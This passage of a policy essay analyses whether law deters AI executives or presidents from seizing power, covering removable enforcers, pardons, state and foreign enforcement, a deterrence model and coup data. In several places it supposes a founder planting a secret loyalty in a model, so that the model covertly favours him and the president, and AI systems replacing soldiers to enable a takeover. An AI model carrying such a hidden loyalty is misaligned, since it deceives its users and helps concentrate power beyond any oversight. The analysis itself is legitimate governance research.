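A company's ability to refuse may also protect the public. Davidson and colleagues worry about military AI that obeys one leader, and such AI is harder to build when a company won't supply AI for autonomous killing. But this protection works only if the other capable companies refuse too, and they would risk breaking antitrust law if they agreed to refuse together.

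## Ask who would enforce the law against an AI executive

If the leading AI companies agreed with each other to refuse military work, the Justice Department or the FTC would decide whether to bring an antitrust case, and the president can dismiss the heads of both. Most of the federal law that binds AI executives also depends on officials the president can dismiss, so a maximum sentence of 20 years doesn't matter much if the president is the executive's friend.

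| Law | Who can bring a case | Can the president dismiss them? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal criminal law | Justice Department | Yes |
| Export controls and military procurement | Commerce and Defense Departments | Yes |
| Securities law | SEC, Justice Department, investors | Yes, except investors |
| Antitrust law | Justice Department, FTC, states, injured companies | Only the federal agencies |
| Fiduciary duties | The board or shareholders | No |
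| State AI laws | State attorneys general | No |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | No |

Until recently, the FTC would have had a different answer in the last column.

### The end of independent regulators

The FTC has five commissioners, who serve seven-year terms. By law, the president could remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed Commissioner William Humphrey over policy, and after Humphrey died his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Supreme Court ruled for the estate in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), reasoning that the FTC acted more like a legislature or a court than like part of the executive. Congress then set up dozens of agencies on the same model.

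In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a single president, who can't carry out the laws alone and so must be able to remove the people who do it for him. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies in the government's name, and Roberts counted all of these as executive work.

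Roberts argued that presidential control of the agencies makes regulators answerable to voters, because when the agencies do badly, people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also thought that independence had never taken politics out of regulation, because an agency that doesn't answer to the president tends to follow Congress.

Justice Sotomayor replied for the dissenters that the FTC already answered to the president in several ways. The president chose its chair, influenced its budget and could dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job. She said protection from dismissal was meant only to stop a president from using the agency against political enemies or to do favours for allies. She added that a rule reserving seats for the other party is useless if the president can dismiss whoever sits in them.

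For AI executives, Sotomayor's worry seems better founded. Voters can punish a president for a bad regulation, but they will rarely hear about an investigation that nobody opened, and a president in a second term can't run again. Roberts's argument still has some merit, because a president who wanted to restrain a powerful founder could now do it faster, without waiting for commissioners' terms to run out.

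The SEC matters more than the FTC to a listed AI company, and the ruling very probably covers it too. The statute that created the SEC never expressly protected its commissioners from removal, though judges generally assumed they were protected. According to the ABA Journal, Sotomayor named the SEC among the agencies the ruling would disrupt. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) is more cautious. It notes that the Court decided only about the FTC, but describes similar protections at other agencies as vulnerable. The law firm Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* notes that the agencies keep all their powers, and only control over the people using them has changed.

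On the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In August 2025, Trump tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to let her stay while her lawsuit continues, because Trump hadn't given her proper notice and a chance to answer. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority also upheld the governors' protection from dismissal without cause, relying on the history of the first national banks, whose directors answered to private stockholders.

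The Federal Reserve is the only exception so far. It sets interest rates and supervises banks, so it would have little to do with an AI company or its executives unless the company bought a bank.

### Fewer cases, and softer terms for companies

The number of SEC cases was falling before the Court ruled.

| SEC fiscal year (October to September) | New cases | Follow-on cases | Cases over late filings | Total |
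|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 431 | 93 | 59 | 583 |
| 2025 | 303 | 69 | 84 | 456 |
| 2026 | 235 | 113 | None reported | 348 |

New cases are the better measure of SEC enforcement, because follow-on cases seek to bar people from the securities industry after a conviction or a court order. New cases fell by 45% in two years. *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture of SEC Enforcement Trajectory* (Huffman, Jindra and Johannesson, 2026) gives a range of 583 to 862 total actions a year between 2018 and 2024, so 2024 was already a low year. The Sidley partners Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen call the 2025 total the lowest in at least 20 years.

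The SEC (2026) defends its record by noting that two-thirds of its new cases in 2026, about 157, charged at least one individual. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said that the number of cases is not the best measure of success. He has a point, since an agency that stops suing over late paperwork may protect investors just as well. But Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries in 1H FY 2026* found only five actions against listed companies and their subsidiaries in half a year, the fewest for that half in at least 16 years. That category includes Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic.

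Criminal cases show a similar decline. Wiggins (2026) reported in *US Department of Justice loses a quarter of its lawyers* that white-collar prosecutions in 2025 were at their lowest in at least four decades. The Economist's *There's never been a better time to commit financial fraud* (2026) counted 2,008 such prosecutions in the six months to March 2026, which put the year on course for about half the level of 20 years earlier. In TRAC's *White Collar Crime Prosecutions for June 2026* (2026), securities fraud accounts for 3% of that month's 428 cases, or about 13 defendants nationwide.

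Some Justice Department figures, however, show an increase. The department's Fraud Section charged 265 defendants in 2025, more than 10% up on the year before. It also indicted three companies after indicting none for over 15 years, according to the department's *Criminal Division's Fraud Section Announces Historic Year*. Brattle's *Trends in White Collar Crime* (2026) helps explain the difference. Prosecutors are bringing more cases about healthcare and government programmes and fewer about traditional financial fraud. Corruption, banking and cryptocurrency cases have fallen most, while investment fraud cases have stayed fairly stable. A case against an AI executive would therefore be in a growing category if it concerned cheating a government programme, and in a roughly steady one if it concerned lying to investors.

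On 10 March 2026 the department also announced a new policy of leniency towards companies, but not individuals. Unless there are aggravating circumstances, it will decline to prosecute a company that reports its own crime, cooperates and puts things right. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ Releases New Uniform Corporate Enforcement Policy* adds that a company that narrowly misses these conditions can still expect a non-prosecution agreement and a 50% to 75% cut in the penalty.

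This policy could be quite useful against a chief executive who built a secret loyalty into a model. A board that found out could save the company by handing over the chief executive and the evidence. It works only if the board can act against the chief executive, so it would probably work better at Anthropic than at SpaceX. The policy also lets the department choose whom to forgive, and the president can influence that choice.

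### What a pardon removes

A president can also grant clemency after prosecutors have won a case. According to City AM's *Donald Trump ushers in 2026 with series of white-collar pardons* (2026), the Financial Times counted reprieves for 42 people in white-collar cases in the first year of Trump's second term, and ten more within days of the term's first anniversary.

Trevor Milton founded the electric truck company Nikola and promoted it with a video of a prototype that seemed to be moving under its own power but was rolling down a hill. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Trump pardoned him in March 2025, before he had served any of the sentence. The pardon also ended prosecutors' attempt to make him repay investors. They had just asked for $695.2 million, according to House Judiciary Democrats (2026), though *Trump's pardons wipe out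 payments to defrauded victims* (Reinhard and Schaffer, 2025) gives the sum as $660 million. Milton and his wife had donated more than $1.8 million to committees supporting Trump's campaign.

On the same day, Trump pardoned a company, HDR Global Trading, which owned the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Ten weeks earlier, a judge had sentenced the company to two years' probation and a $100 million fine for breaking a law against money laundering, according to the Justice Department's *Clemency Grants by President Donald J. Trump (2025-Present)*. The pardon ended the probation and cancelled whatever the company still owed.

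Changpeng Zhao of Binance had already served his four-month sentence when Trump pardoned him in October 2025, so the pardon mainly removed his conviction. Bloomberg Law's *Binance Founder Zhao Wins Trump Pardon in Latest Clemency* (2025) notes that Binance had helped a Trump family business launch a digital currency. The White House presented the pardon as correcting an unfair prosecution under President Biden. Trump later said he did not know who Zhao was.

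The Democrats' report claims that Trump's clemency has cost victims and taxpayers nearly $1.7 billion. The report is partisan, and if its total includes Milton's $695 million, about 40% of it is money that no judge had yet ordered anyone to pay. But the clemency warrants are public, and they show that a president can remove a business leader's punishment after the leader loses in court.

A president can pardon someone before any charge, though not before the crime. Biden issued such pardons in January 2025 to several people he thought Trump might prosecute. So a president could pardon an AI executive whose scheme had just come to light, and no later president could revoke the pardon.

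A pardon doesn't cover state crimes, which is its main limit. In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court confirmed that a state may prosecute someone for conduct the federal government has already punished, because each has its own laws. In December 2025 Trump announced a pardon for Tina Peters, a former county clerk who had helped an outsider get access to voting equipment. Colorado kept her in prison because a state court had convicted her. Pardons don't cancel private debts either, so Milton's pardon left in place a 2023 arbitration order to pay Nikola about $165 million.

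### State attorneys general and prosecutors

States are the strongest enforcers outside the president's control. Every state bans deceptive business practices, so an attorney general could sue an AI company that sold a secretly biased chatbot as neutral, even if no investor lost money. New York's Martin Act goes further than federal securities law, because the attorney general can win a civil fraud case without proving intent. State prosecutors can bring charges for fraud, and for murder or assault if someone used armed AI to take power. States also run elections, so if a president tried to postpone one, state officials could hold it anyway. But states can do little about a company that openly keeps its best model for itself.

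A state judge can issue a temporary order in days, but a penalty takes years. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, began investigating Trump's business in 2019, sued in 2022 and won in February 2024. In August 2025 an appeals court upheld the finding of fraud but threw out the penalty, which had grown to about $500 million.

A president can obstruct state enforcement in several ways. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If an executive was carrying out federal work, defence lawyers could argue that the Constitution protects the executive from state prosecution for acts that federal law authorised. A president can also target the officials who enforce state law. Federal prosecutors indicted James for mortgage fraud in October 2025. A judge dismissed the case the next month because the prosecutor's appointment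 was unlawful, and two grand juries then refused to indict her again. She kept her job, but the case may have made other attorneys general more cautious.

### Private plaintiffs

Investors can sue an executive who lied to them, customers can sue over a rigged product, and rivals can sue over an illegal agreement. Shareholders can sue over disloyalty, within the tight limits Delaware and Texas now set. These suits work fairly well against covert favouritism and lying, but badly against armed AI, because federal judges generally refuse to hear people whose only complaint is a danger that everyone shares. People directly harmed by an emergency decree can sue the government to block it.

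A private plaintiff with good evidence can get an injunction within weeks, but companies' terms of use often make this harder. OpenAI's terms for American consumers, for example, require arbitration for most disputes unless the customer opts out within 30 days.

The government can also stop a private lawsuit by claiming that the case would reveal state secrets. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit against Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, by men who said it had helped the CIA fly them to countries where interrogators tortured them. The government wasn't a defendant, but it joined the case to protect its secrets. An AI company that had done classified work for the president could benefit in the same way.

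### Employees who report wrongdoing

Employees can't punish anyone, but every other enforcer depends on them for evidence, and they can act faster than any court. An engineer who finds a secret loyalty in an AI model could tell a state attorney general, a journalist and the European Commission on the same afternoon.

The SEC paid about $60 million to 48 whistleblowers in fiscal 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), compared with $255 million to 47 the year before. The total depends heavily on the size of a few cases, so the drop may not be a trend. The SEC also received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals, which suggests that people are still reporting to the agency even as it brings fewer cases.

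If a company cheats the government, for example by selling the Defense Department a rigged model, an employee can sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act and keep a share of any money recovered. But in 2023 the Supreme Court held that the Justice Department can take over such a case and have it dismissed over the employee's objection, so an employee suing an ally of the president would have to expect the department to do so.

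Secrecy is the other obstacle. In 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that the company's agreements discouraged staff from talking to regulators. An engineer who goes to the press about a classified project could be committing a crime.

### The EU and other foreign authorities

Foreign regulators can move fast when a product is on sale in their country. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline there the same day for about four weeks. In August 2024 a Brazilian judge, Alexandre de Moraes, blocked Elon Musk's social network X across the country after it defied his orders. X complied and returned in October.

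Foreign authorities could therefore punish a company for a deceptive model and shut it out of a large market. They could also arrest its chief executive during a visit, as France arrested Pavel Durov. They have far less power over a model that the company uses only inside the United States, or over anything the US government does with it. An executive who stays at home is fairly safe, because the US secretary of state makes the final decision on extradition.

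The president can put pressure on foreign officials too. In July 2025 the Trump administration imposed financial sanctions on Moraes, partly over his orders against American platforms. That December it lifted them and barred Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner behind the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the country. The EU can withstand such pressure better than most, but a smaller country might decide against pursuing a case against an American founder because of it.

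### Being in or out of favour

An executive's legal risk therefore depends heavily on their relationship with the president. In June 2025, days after leaving a White House post, Musk attacked Trump's budget bill, and Trump threatened to cancel federal contracts and subsidies for Musk's companies. The two later reconciled, and the statutes that applied to Musk hardly changed in the meantime.

The government can put pressure on an executive at odds with the president through more than the usual criminal and securities laws. It can also use its contracts and its control over exports, as it did in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Even an investigation that ends without a penalty costs money and scares customers. Courts offer some protection. In 2025 the FTC demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that had criticised X, and a judge blocked the demand because it looked like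 retaliation. But a judge can step in only after the agency has acted, and the target has to pay for lawyers in the meantime.

An executive whom the government favours faces less legal risk than the statutes suggest. In February 2025 the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that had donated $1 million to Trump's inauguration. The donation may not have been the reason, since the new commissioners had long thought the SEC's cryptocurrency cases were legally wrong. Part of the problem is that outsiders can seldom tell a favour from an honest change of policy.

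An executive's favour with the president can also end. Federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, and six for securities fraud, so a crime committed late in one presidency can still be prosecuted in the next. A favoured executive who had committed a serious crime would want a pardon before the president left office.

In a seizure of power, federal law is strongest against an AI executive who plots against the president and weakest against one who plots with the president. In the second case, only the states, private plaintiffs, employees and foreign authorities would be left to act.

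### China's control over its executives

China's ruling party controls business leaders closely and doesn't need to win a court case to do it. Jack Ma, who founded the technology company Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech on 24 October 2020. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the authorities halted the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant Group, which would have raised more than $34 billion. Ma was not seen in public until January 2021. That April, regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market position, and in 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant.

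Bao Fan, a banker who had arranged many of China's biggest technology deals, vanished in February 2023. His company could say only that he was cooperating with an investigation. He resigned a year later, and Chinese media reported his release in August 2025. China's anti-corruption bodies can hold people for months without access to a lawyer. Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of the chipmaker Tsinghua Unigroup, did get a trial. In 2025 a court convicted him of corruption and gave him a suspended death sentence, which in China usually becomes life in prison.

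Company leaders can also be forgiven. In February 2025 Ma sat in the front row at Xi Jinping's meeting with business leaders, which Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, also attended. That month the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

A Chinese AI executive would find it extremely hard to seize power from the party, and almost as hard to refuse to help the party. Anthropic could sue the US government and win at least some of its case, but no Chinese company could expect to do the same against its own government. The party's tight control of executives therefore makes a coup by a company less likely in China, but it gives the public no protection from the ruler.

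### Counting enforcers instead of laws

Arguments that executives are safely under the law often list statutes and maximum sentences. A list that cites no cases, or only cases against small companies, is a warning sign. A reader can check such a list by crossing out every law that nobody would be both willing and able to enforce in the situation at hand.

A founder might control the board, get on well with the president, and have the company's model secretly favour both of them. Federal criminal law would then go unenforced, because only the Justice Department, which answers to the president, can prosecute federal crimes. The SEC would not use its powers either. The founder's duties to the company would probably also go unenforced, since the directors owe their seats to the founder and a shareholder would struggle to get evidence. State fraud and consumer law, investors' own lawsuits and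 EU fines could still apply, but only if an engineer disclosed what the model was doing.

If the founder falls out with the president, all the federal laws go back on the list. The list would also need to include less obvious powers, such as export controls and government purchasing.

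## Test whether punishment deters attempts to seize power

Even a willing prosecutor can usually punish only plotters who fail. Someone deciding whether to attempt a coup will therefore weigh the chance of success against the consequences of failure. A simple model of that decision shows when the legal difference between executives and heads of state should matter.

### A simple model

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the plotter values success at *V*. A plotter who fails has a probability *q* of punishment, which would cost them *C*. A plotter who succeeds faces no punishment. The expected gain is pV and the expected loss is (1 − p)qC, so an attempt pays if:

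p / (1 − p) > qC / V

The left side is the odds of success, and the right side is a plotter's expected punishment after failing, as a fraction of the prize.

If a plotter fears the punishment exactly as much as they want power (C = V), an attempt is worthwhile to them when p, the chance of success, is greater than q / (1 + q), where q is the chance of punishment after failure. If q is 90% for an executive but only 30% for a head of state, because of immunity, pardons and friendly prosecutors, the executive needs p to be above about 0.47 and the head of state needs it to be above about 0.23. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured q for either group.

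If both have a 35% chance of success, the head of state can expect to gain 0.155V and the executive can expect to lose 0.235V, so the law deters only the executive. At 15% both can expect to lose, and at 60% both can expect to gain. The legal difference therefore changes behaviour only when p is between 0.23 and 0.47, and it would become irrelevant if AI raised p above 0.47 for everyone.

The thresholds depend heavily on how much the plotter wants power:

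| Cost of punishment compared with the value of power | Executive needs p above | Head of state needs p above |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Equal | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Five times | 0.82 | 0.60 |

The law would barely deter an executive or a head of state who wants power ten times as much as they fear prison. Founders of technology companies may be unusually close to having such preferences. Elon Musk has said that he gave SpaceX about a one in ten chance of success when he started it, which was a sensible bet only because he valued success so highly. Founders may also overestimate their chance of success, and plotters act on the odds they believe in.

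The figure of 0.9 is probably too high for an executive whom the president protects. If the president would pardon the executive or stop the investigation, the executive's q might also be 0.3, and the difference between the two groups would disappear.

The model also assumes that someone who doesn't attempt a coup loses nothing, but a president who is about to lose an election and then face trial does lose something. If the president would lose 0.2V by leaving office, the threshold falls from 0.23 to about 0.08. Most executives have no comparable reason to take that risk, because they can retire rich.

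### Getting caught while preparing

Many plots fail before the attempt. Let *d* be the probability that someone discovers the plot in time to stop it. If discovery leads to the same expected punishment as a failed attempt, the plotter's overall chance of success falls from p to (1 − d)p, and this smaller number must exceed the threshold.

With C again equal to V, an executive with a 50% chance of discovery needs p above 0.95 for the attempt to be worthwhile. If the executive's d is above about 0.53, the attempt isn't worthwhile even if it would certainly succeed once it began. A head of state with a 10% chance of discovery needs p above only 0.26.

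The two groups probably differ in this way, because discovery mainly threatens plotters who have to hide. An executive who builds a secret loyalty into a model has to conceal it from engineers, auditors, customers and the board. A president can publicly order the armed forces to buy AI that obeys presidential commands, and news reports of the order wouldn't reveal a crime.

The risk of discovery therefore limits the conclusion that AI makes the law irrelevant by raising p, because even an executive with an excellent plan could be caught while preparing. But AI can also lower d, since an executive who needs fewer engineers has fewer people who could expose the plan. Preparation is also often punished less severely than an open attempt, so these thresholds are somewhat too high for an executive.

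The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center gives a rough idea of how often plotters get caught early. Its dataset lists 1,161 coup events between 1945 and early 2026, of which 472 succeeded, 408 were failed attempts, and 281 were thwarted conspiracies. So about 24% of known plots ended before an attempt, and about 54% of the attempts succeeded. The 24% could be too high or too low, because rulers sometimes invent plots as an excuse to purge rivals, and the dataset can't include plotters who gave up and kept quiet.

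### Winners rarely stand trial

In the model, a successful plotter goes unpunished. This has mostly been true historically, because whoever wins controls the prosecutors and can rewrite the law.

Thailand is the clearest example of coup makers escaping punishment. According to *Without Account* (2021), a study of Thai legal history, the country had twelve successful coups between 1932 and 2018, and the people behind each one gave themselves an amnesty in a new constitution, a separate law or both. Thai Lawyers for Human Rights describes amnesty as the third component of a successful coup, after ousting the government and abolishing the constitution.

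Other countries have also amnestied coup leaders. In 2021, Mali's interim parliament amnestied Colonel Assimi Goïta and other officers for two coups within a year, according to Mwanzo TV's *Leaders of the two recent coups in Mali have been granted amnesty*. In Gabon, General Brice Oligui Nguema led a coup in 2023 and won a presidential election in April 2025. That August, his government amnestied the participants, according to International IDEA's *Government grants general amnesty to participants in 2019 and 2023 coups* (2025). It also freed the imprisoned leader of a failed 2019 coup, whose punishment ended because the 2023 coup had succeeded.

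The African Union has a rule against coup leaders standing in the elections that follow their coups. Amani Africa's *Coup d’état continues to surge* criticises the Union for lifting Gabon's suspension after coup leader Nguema won the election with about 90% of the vote.

Some countries try to prevent this by writing the punishment into the constitution, which is harder to change than ordinary law. In *Constitutional Coup-Proofing*, Crouch and Sperfeldt (2025) found 64 constitutions with clauses against coups. Some make taking part in a coup a crime, some ban coup leaders from public office, and others give citizens a right or duty to resist. Crouch and Sperfeldt studied what the clauses say, not whether they work, and one of their examples is discouraging. The Central African Republic's 1994 constitution declared opposition to taking power by force, but François Bozizé, a former army chief,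 did so in 2003, and his 2004 constitution kept a similar declaration.

A successful plotter can also replace the constitution. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Coups and Constitutional Change*, put the chance of a new constitution after a successful coup at 42%.

Coup leaders are sometimes punished years later. Chun Doo-hwan seized power in South Korea in 1979 and 1980 and ruled until 1988. A court sentenced him to death in 1996, a higher court reduced the sentence to life imprisonment, and a presidential pardon freed him in December 1997. Crouch and Sperfeldt note that such trials tend to happen once a coup's supporters are too weak to resist them.

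A remote risk of this kind raises the model's thresholds only slightly. If a successful plotter has a one in five chance of later bearing the full cost C, the executive's threshold rises from 0.47 to 0.53 and the head of state's from 0.23 to 0.27. Even these increases assume that the winner eventually loses power, which might not happen if the ruler's AI systems had replaced the soldiers and officials.

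### Certainty, speed and severity

In the model, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity. Criminologists have found that real offenders don't behave like this. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, concludes from the literature that the likelihood of punishment affects behaviour most, followed by speed and then severity. Durlauf and Nagin found little evidence that harsher sentences deter much and substantial evidence that more certain punishment does. They consider the police the most important people in deterrence, because nobody can punish a crime that goes undetected.

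Two studies show how researchers separate these effects. In Florida, sentences become much harsher when an offender turns 18, so the economists David Lee and Justin McCrary compared young people just before and just after that birthday. Offending fell by only about 2%, which could have been chance. McCrary and Aaron Chalfin studied police numbers in 242 US cities from 1960 to 2010 and estimated that 10% more police led to about 3% fewer violent crimes and 7% fewer murders.

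Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence* offers an explanation that fits executives fairly well. Part of the punishment for getting caught is informal, such as other people's disapproval, and it starts when the accusation becomes public. If prosecutors charged a chief executive with rigging a model, the executive would lose customers, friends and probably the job long before a judge chose between a five-year and a twenty-year sentence.

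If this carries over to coups, the heavy maximum sentences for seditious conspiracy and treason deter less than they seem to. An inspector who might find a secret loyalty in an AI system, or an engineer who might report it, probably deters more. This would support the claim that executives are safer only if someone is monitoring them.

This research may not carry over very well to attempts to seize power. Most of it concerns theft, violence and drugs, and some of the offenders have broken the law often enough to learn how likely they are to get caught. A coup plotter usually gets one try and has nobody to learn from. The stakes are also much higher, and a person who would risk death to rule a country may not respond to incentives the way a car thief does.

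Punishment also seems to do little to reform the people who receive it. According to the US National Institute of Justice, scientists have found no evidence that harsher prison conditions reduce reoffending. Hugo Chávez went to prison for leading a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992 and won the presidency in 1998. Jerry Rawlings attempted a coup in Ghana in May 1979, failed, and succeeded the next month.

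### Coups and self-coups since 1945

Political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright helped build Colpus, a dataset of coups. In December 2024, just after Yoon Suk Yeol's failed martial law decree, they wrote in Asia Times that they had recorded 46 attempted self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the past decade. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups.

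An 80% success rate gives odds of four to one in the model, so even certain punishment would have to be four times as bad as power is good to deter anyone. On these figures, a typical head of state who attempts a self-coup is far above both thresholds, and it hardly matters whether q is 0.3 or 0.9.

But the success rate can't show that deterrence fails. If the threat of punishment deterred every leader with poor odds, only leaders with good odds would attempt a self-coup, and most attempts would succeed, as Chin and Wright found. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a doctoral thesis by Zhu Qi, tried to allow for this problem by jointly estimating whether a coup happens and whether it succeeds. It found that the expected chance of success significantly affects whether anyone tries. This supports the part of the model about p but is little evidence about q.

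Definitions also limit the data. Chin and Wright don't count changes made through legal channels, such as the 2017 court ruling that let Bolivian President Evo Morales run for another term. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) combined eight datasets with his own research and verified 147 self-coups by national leaders between 1950 and 2022, noting large discrepancies between the sources. He left out gradual takeovers, the kind of self-coup that Davidson fears in mature democracies and the kind least likely to end in a trial.

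There is better information on what happens to failed plotters in ordinary coups. Good Authority, a political science site, cites an estimate that slightly over 60% of conspirators in failed coups between 1950 and 2010 were imprisoned or executed. Most of the rest faced milder consequences, often demotion or dismissal. If q is 0.6 and C equals V, the threshold is about 0.38. In the Cline Center's data, about 41% of all known plots, including those stopped early, succeeded. A plotter with average odds might therefore have thought a coup barely worth trying, although a different value for C could change that.

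For failed self-coups, the sample is tiny. If more than four in five of the 46 succeeded, at most nine failed. The same researchers wrote about failed plotters in Talking Points Memo's *The Difference Between the Coup Plotters Who Are Held to Account*, after a Brazilian court convicted Jair Bolsonaro in 2025. Between them, the two articles name eight leaders whose self-coups failed:

- **Dumarsais Estimé** of Haiti lost power in a coup in 1950 and went into exile.
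- **Joaquín Balaguer** of the Dominican Republic had to agree to early elections in 1996 and not stand in them.
- **Abdurrahman Wahid** of Indonesia was impeached and lost office in 2001.
- **Lucio Gutiérrez** of Ecuador lost office in 2005.
- **Nayib Bukele** of El Salvador sent armed soldiers into the legislature in 2020, backed down, kept his job and won re-election.
- **Donald Trump** left office in 2021 after trying to overturn his defeat, and won the presidency again in 2024.
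- **Pedro Castillo** of Peru lost office in 2022, and a court later sentenced him to more than 11 years in prison.
- **Yoon Suk Yeol** of South Korea lost office in 2025 and received a life sentence.

Courts convicted only two of the eight leaders, Castillo and Yoon, of the attempt itself. That 25% is close to the illustrative 0.3, but eight cases are too few to give a reliable rate. The articles also differ on which failed leader stayed in office, with one naming only Balaguer and the other only Bukele. Most of the eight did lose office early, but that is a much smaller punishment for a leader who was about to leave anyway than for one with years left to serve.

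Convictions also seem to be recent. Brazil had at least fifteen coups or attempts after 1889, according to the Inter-American Dialogue's *After Bolsonaro’s Conviction, a New, Uncertain Phase for Brazil’s Democracy*, and Bolsonaro was the first leader of one to be convicted. If more courts follow Brazil and South Korea, q for heads of state will rise. These convictions might also deter more attempts than one would expect from their number, because other presidents will have heard of them.

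Whether a self-coup succeeds usually depends on other people. Chin and Wright found that most fail when military and party leaders defect, and GIGA, a German research institute, reports that scholars agree a self-coup needs at least the tacit support of the security forces. AI systems that replaced these people could therefore raise p for heads of state, who already have the better odds, even if the law stayed the same.

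### When prosecution makes leaders cling to power

Fear of punishment can also work in the wrong direction. A leader who expects prison after leaving office has a reason not to leave.

*Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) covers 2,130 leaders from 164 countries who held power between 1919 and 2003, and records how each one lost office and what happened to them over the following year. Of those who left in the regular way, such as by losing an election or reaching a term limit, about 8% went into exile, went to prison or died as a punishment. Of those removed irregularly, usually through a coup, revolt or assassination, 80% did, with 41% going into exile, 22% going to prison and 18% dying.

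These figures cover leaders who lost power, whether or not they had attempted a self-coup, so they don't measure q directly. But they suggest that 0.3 is too low where a failed self-coup is likely to end with soldiers removing the president. Formal immunity would do little to protect a president from execution in that case. With q at 0.8, the head of state's threshold would be 0.44, almost the same as the executive's. Where legislators would impeach the president instead, 0.3 is more plausible, although Goemans's one-year limit excludes slow prosecutions such as Bolsonaro's.

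Leaving office is more dangerous for rulers in some regions than in others. Democratic Audit's *It’s distasteful* (2016) reports that 6.5% of rulers outside the West who had left power since 1989 went to jail, and 2% were killed. In sub-Saharan Africa, 23% went into exile, around 8% went to jail and 5% were killed.

Goemans argues that leaders consider these prospects when choosing policies. A leader who already expects a violent removal has little more to lose, so a risky war that might save them can look attractive. Debs and Goemans argue in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* that leaders are more willing to make concessions when losing office would be less punishing. A self-coup is a similar gamble, and the version of the model in which a leader loses 0.2V by leaving office describes a leader with this reason to gamble.

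Daniel Krcmaric tested a related idea using the 1998 arrest in London of Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator. It was the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international human rights crimes, and governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court that same year. *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (Krcmaric 2018) compares leaders who had presided over mass atrocities with leaders who hadn't. Before 1998, the two groups went into exile at almost identical rates. Since then, the leaders responsible for atrocities have been about six times less likely to do so. They could no longer count as much on a safe retirement abroad, so more of them stayed and fought.

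That change also deterred atrocities. *The Justice Dilemma*, Krcmaric's (2015) doctoral dissertation, found that leaders were about five times less likely to commit atrocities after 1998. But it also found that civil wars lasted significantly longer under leaders responsible for atrocities. The threat of punishment left these leaders with fewer ways out.

This is some of the best evidence that top leaders respond to legal risk at all. It is limited because other things also changed after 1998, and Krcmaric studied atrocities and exile, not self-coups. One of his examples of rulers who clung to power, Bashar al-Assad, fled to Russia in December 2024, so a leader with a powerful ally abroad may still have a safe exit.

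In a democracy, prosecuting former presidents for ordinary crimes probably discourages some crimes, but it also gives a guilty president a reason to stay in office. Prosecuting a failed coup has much less of this drawback, as the Talking Points Memo article points out, because the plotter has already failed and nobody has to persuade them to leave. This is another argument for letting prosecutors charge a sitting president with insurrection, as South Korea does.

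It's less clear how a company leader who had already broken the law would behave. A founder who had built a secret loyalty and feared exposure might go further in the hope of escaping punishment. *The Narrowing Path* (Kim, 2024) offers a distant comparison. It found that, between 1989 and 2017, rebel leaders implicated in serious abuses became more likely to seek exile as their home governments became more exposed to international law, although fewer countries would take them. Like a rebel, a founder doesn't control a state that can protect them. But a founder has lawyers, money and usually a good chance of a settlement, so fleeing or taking power would rarely be the only choices.

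### The East India Company and Warren Hastings

A company has ruled a large population before. The East India Company, an English trading company founded in 1600, raised its own army to protect its business in India. In 1757, Robert Clive led that army to victory over the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. By 1803, the company had about 200,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army.

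Clive came home extremely rich. Parliament investigated him in 1773, and he told the Commons that he was astonished at his own moderation. The House ended by praising his services to the country.

Warren Hastings, the company's first governor-general in Bengal, fared worse but also escaped conviction. The House of Commons impeached him, and his trial before the House of Lords began in February 1788. Edmund Burke, who led the prosecution, accused him of corruption and of extorting money from Indian rulers. The trial took up fewer than 150 days over seven years. Only 29 peers voted on the verdict in April 1795, and they acquitted Hastings of every charge. His defence had cost him about £70,000, and the company gave him a pension of £4,000 a year.

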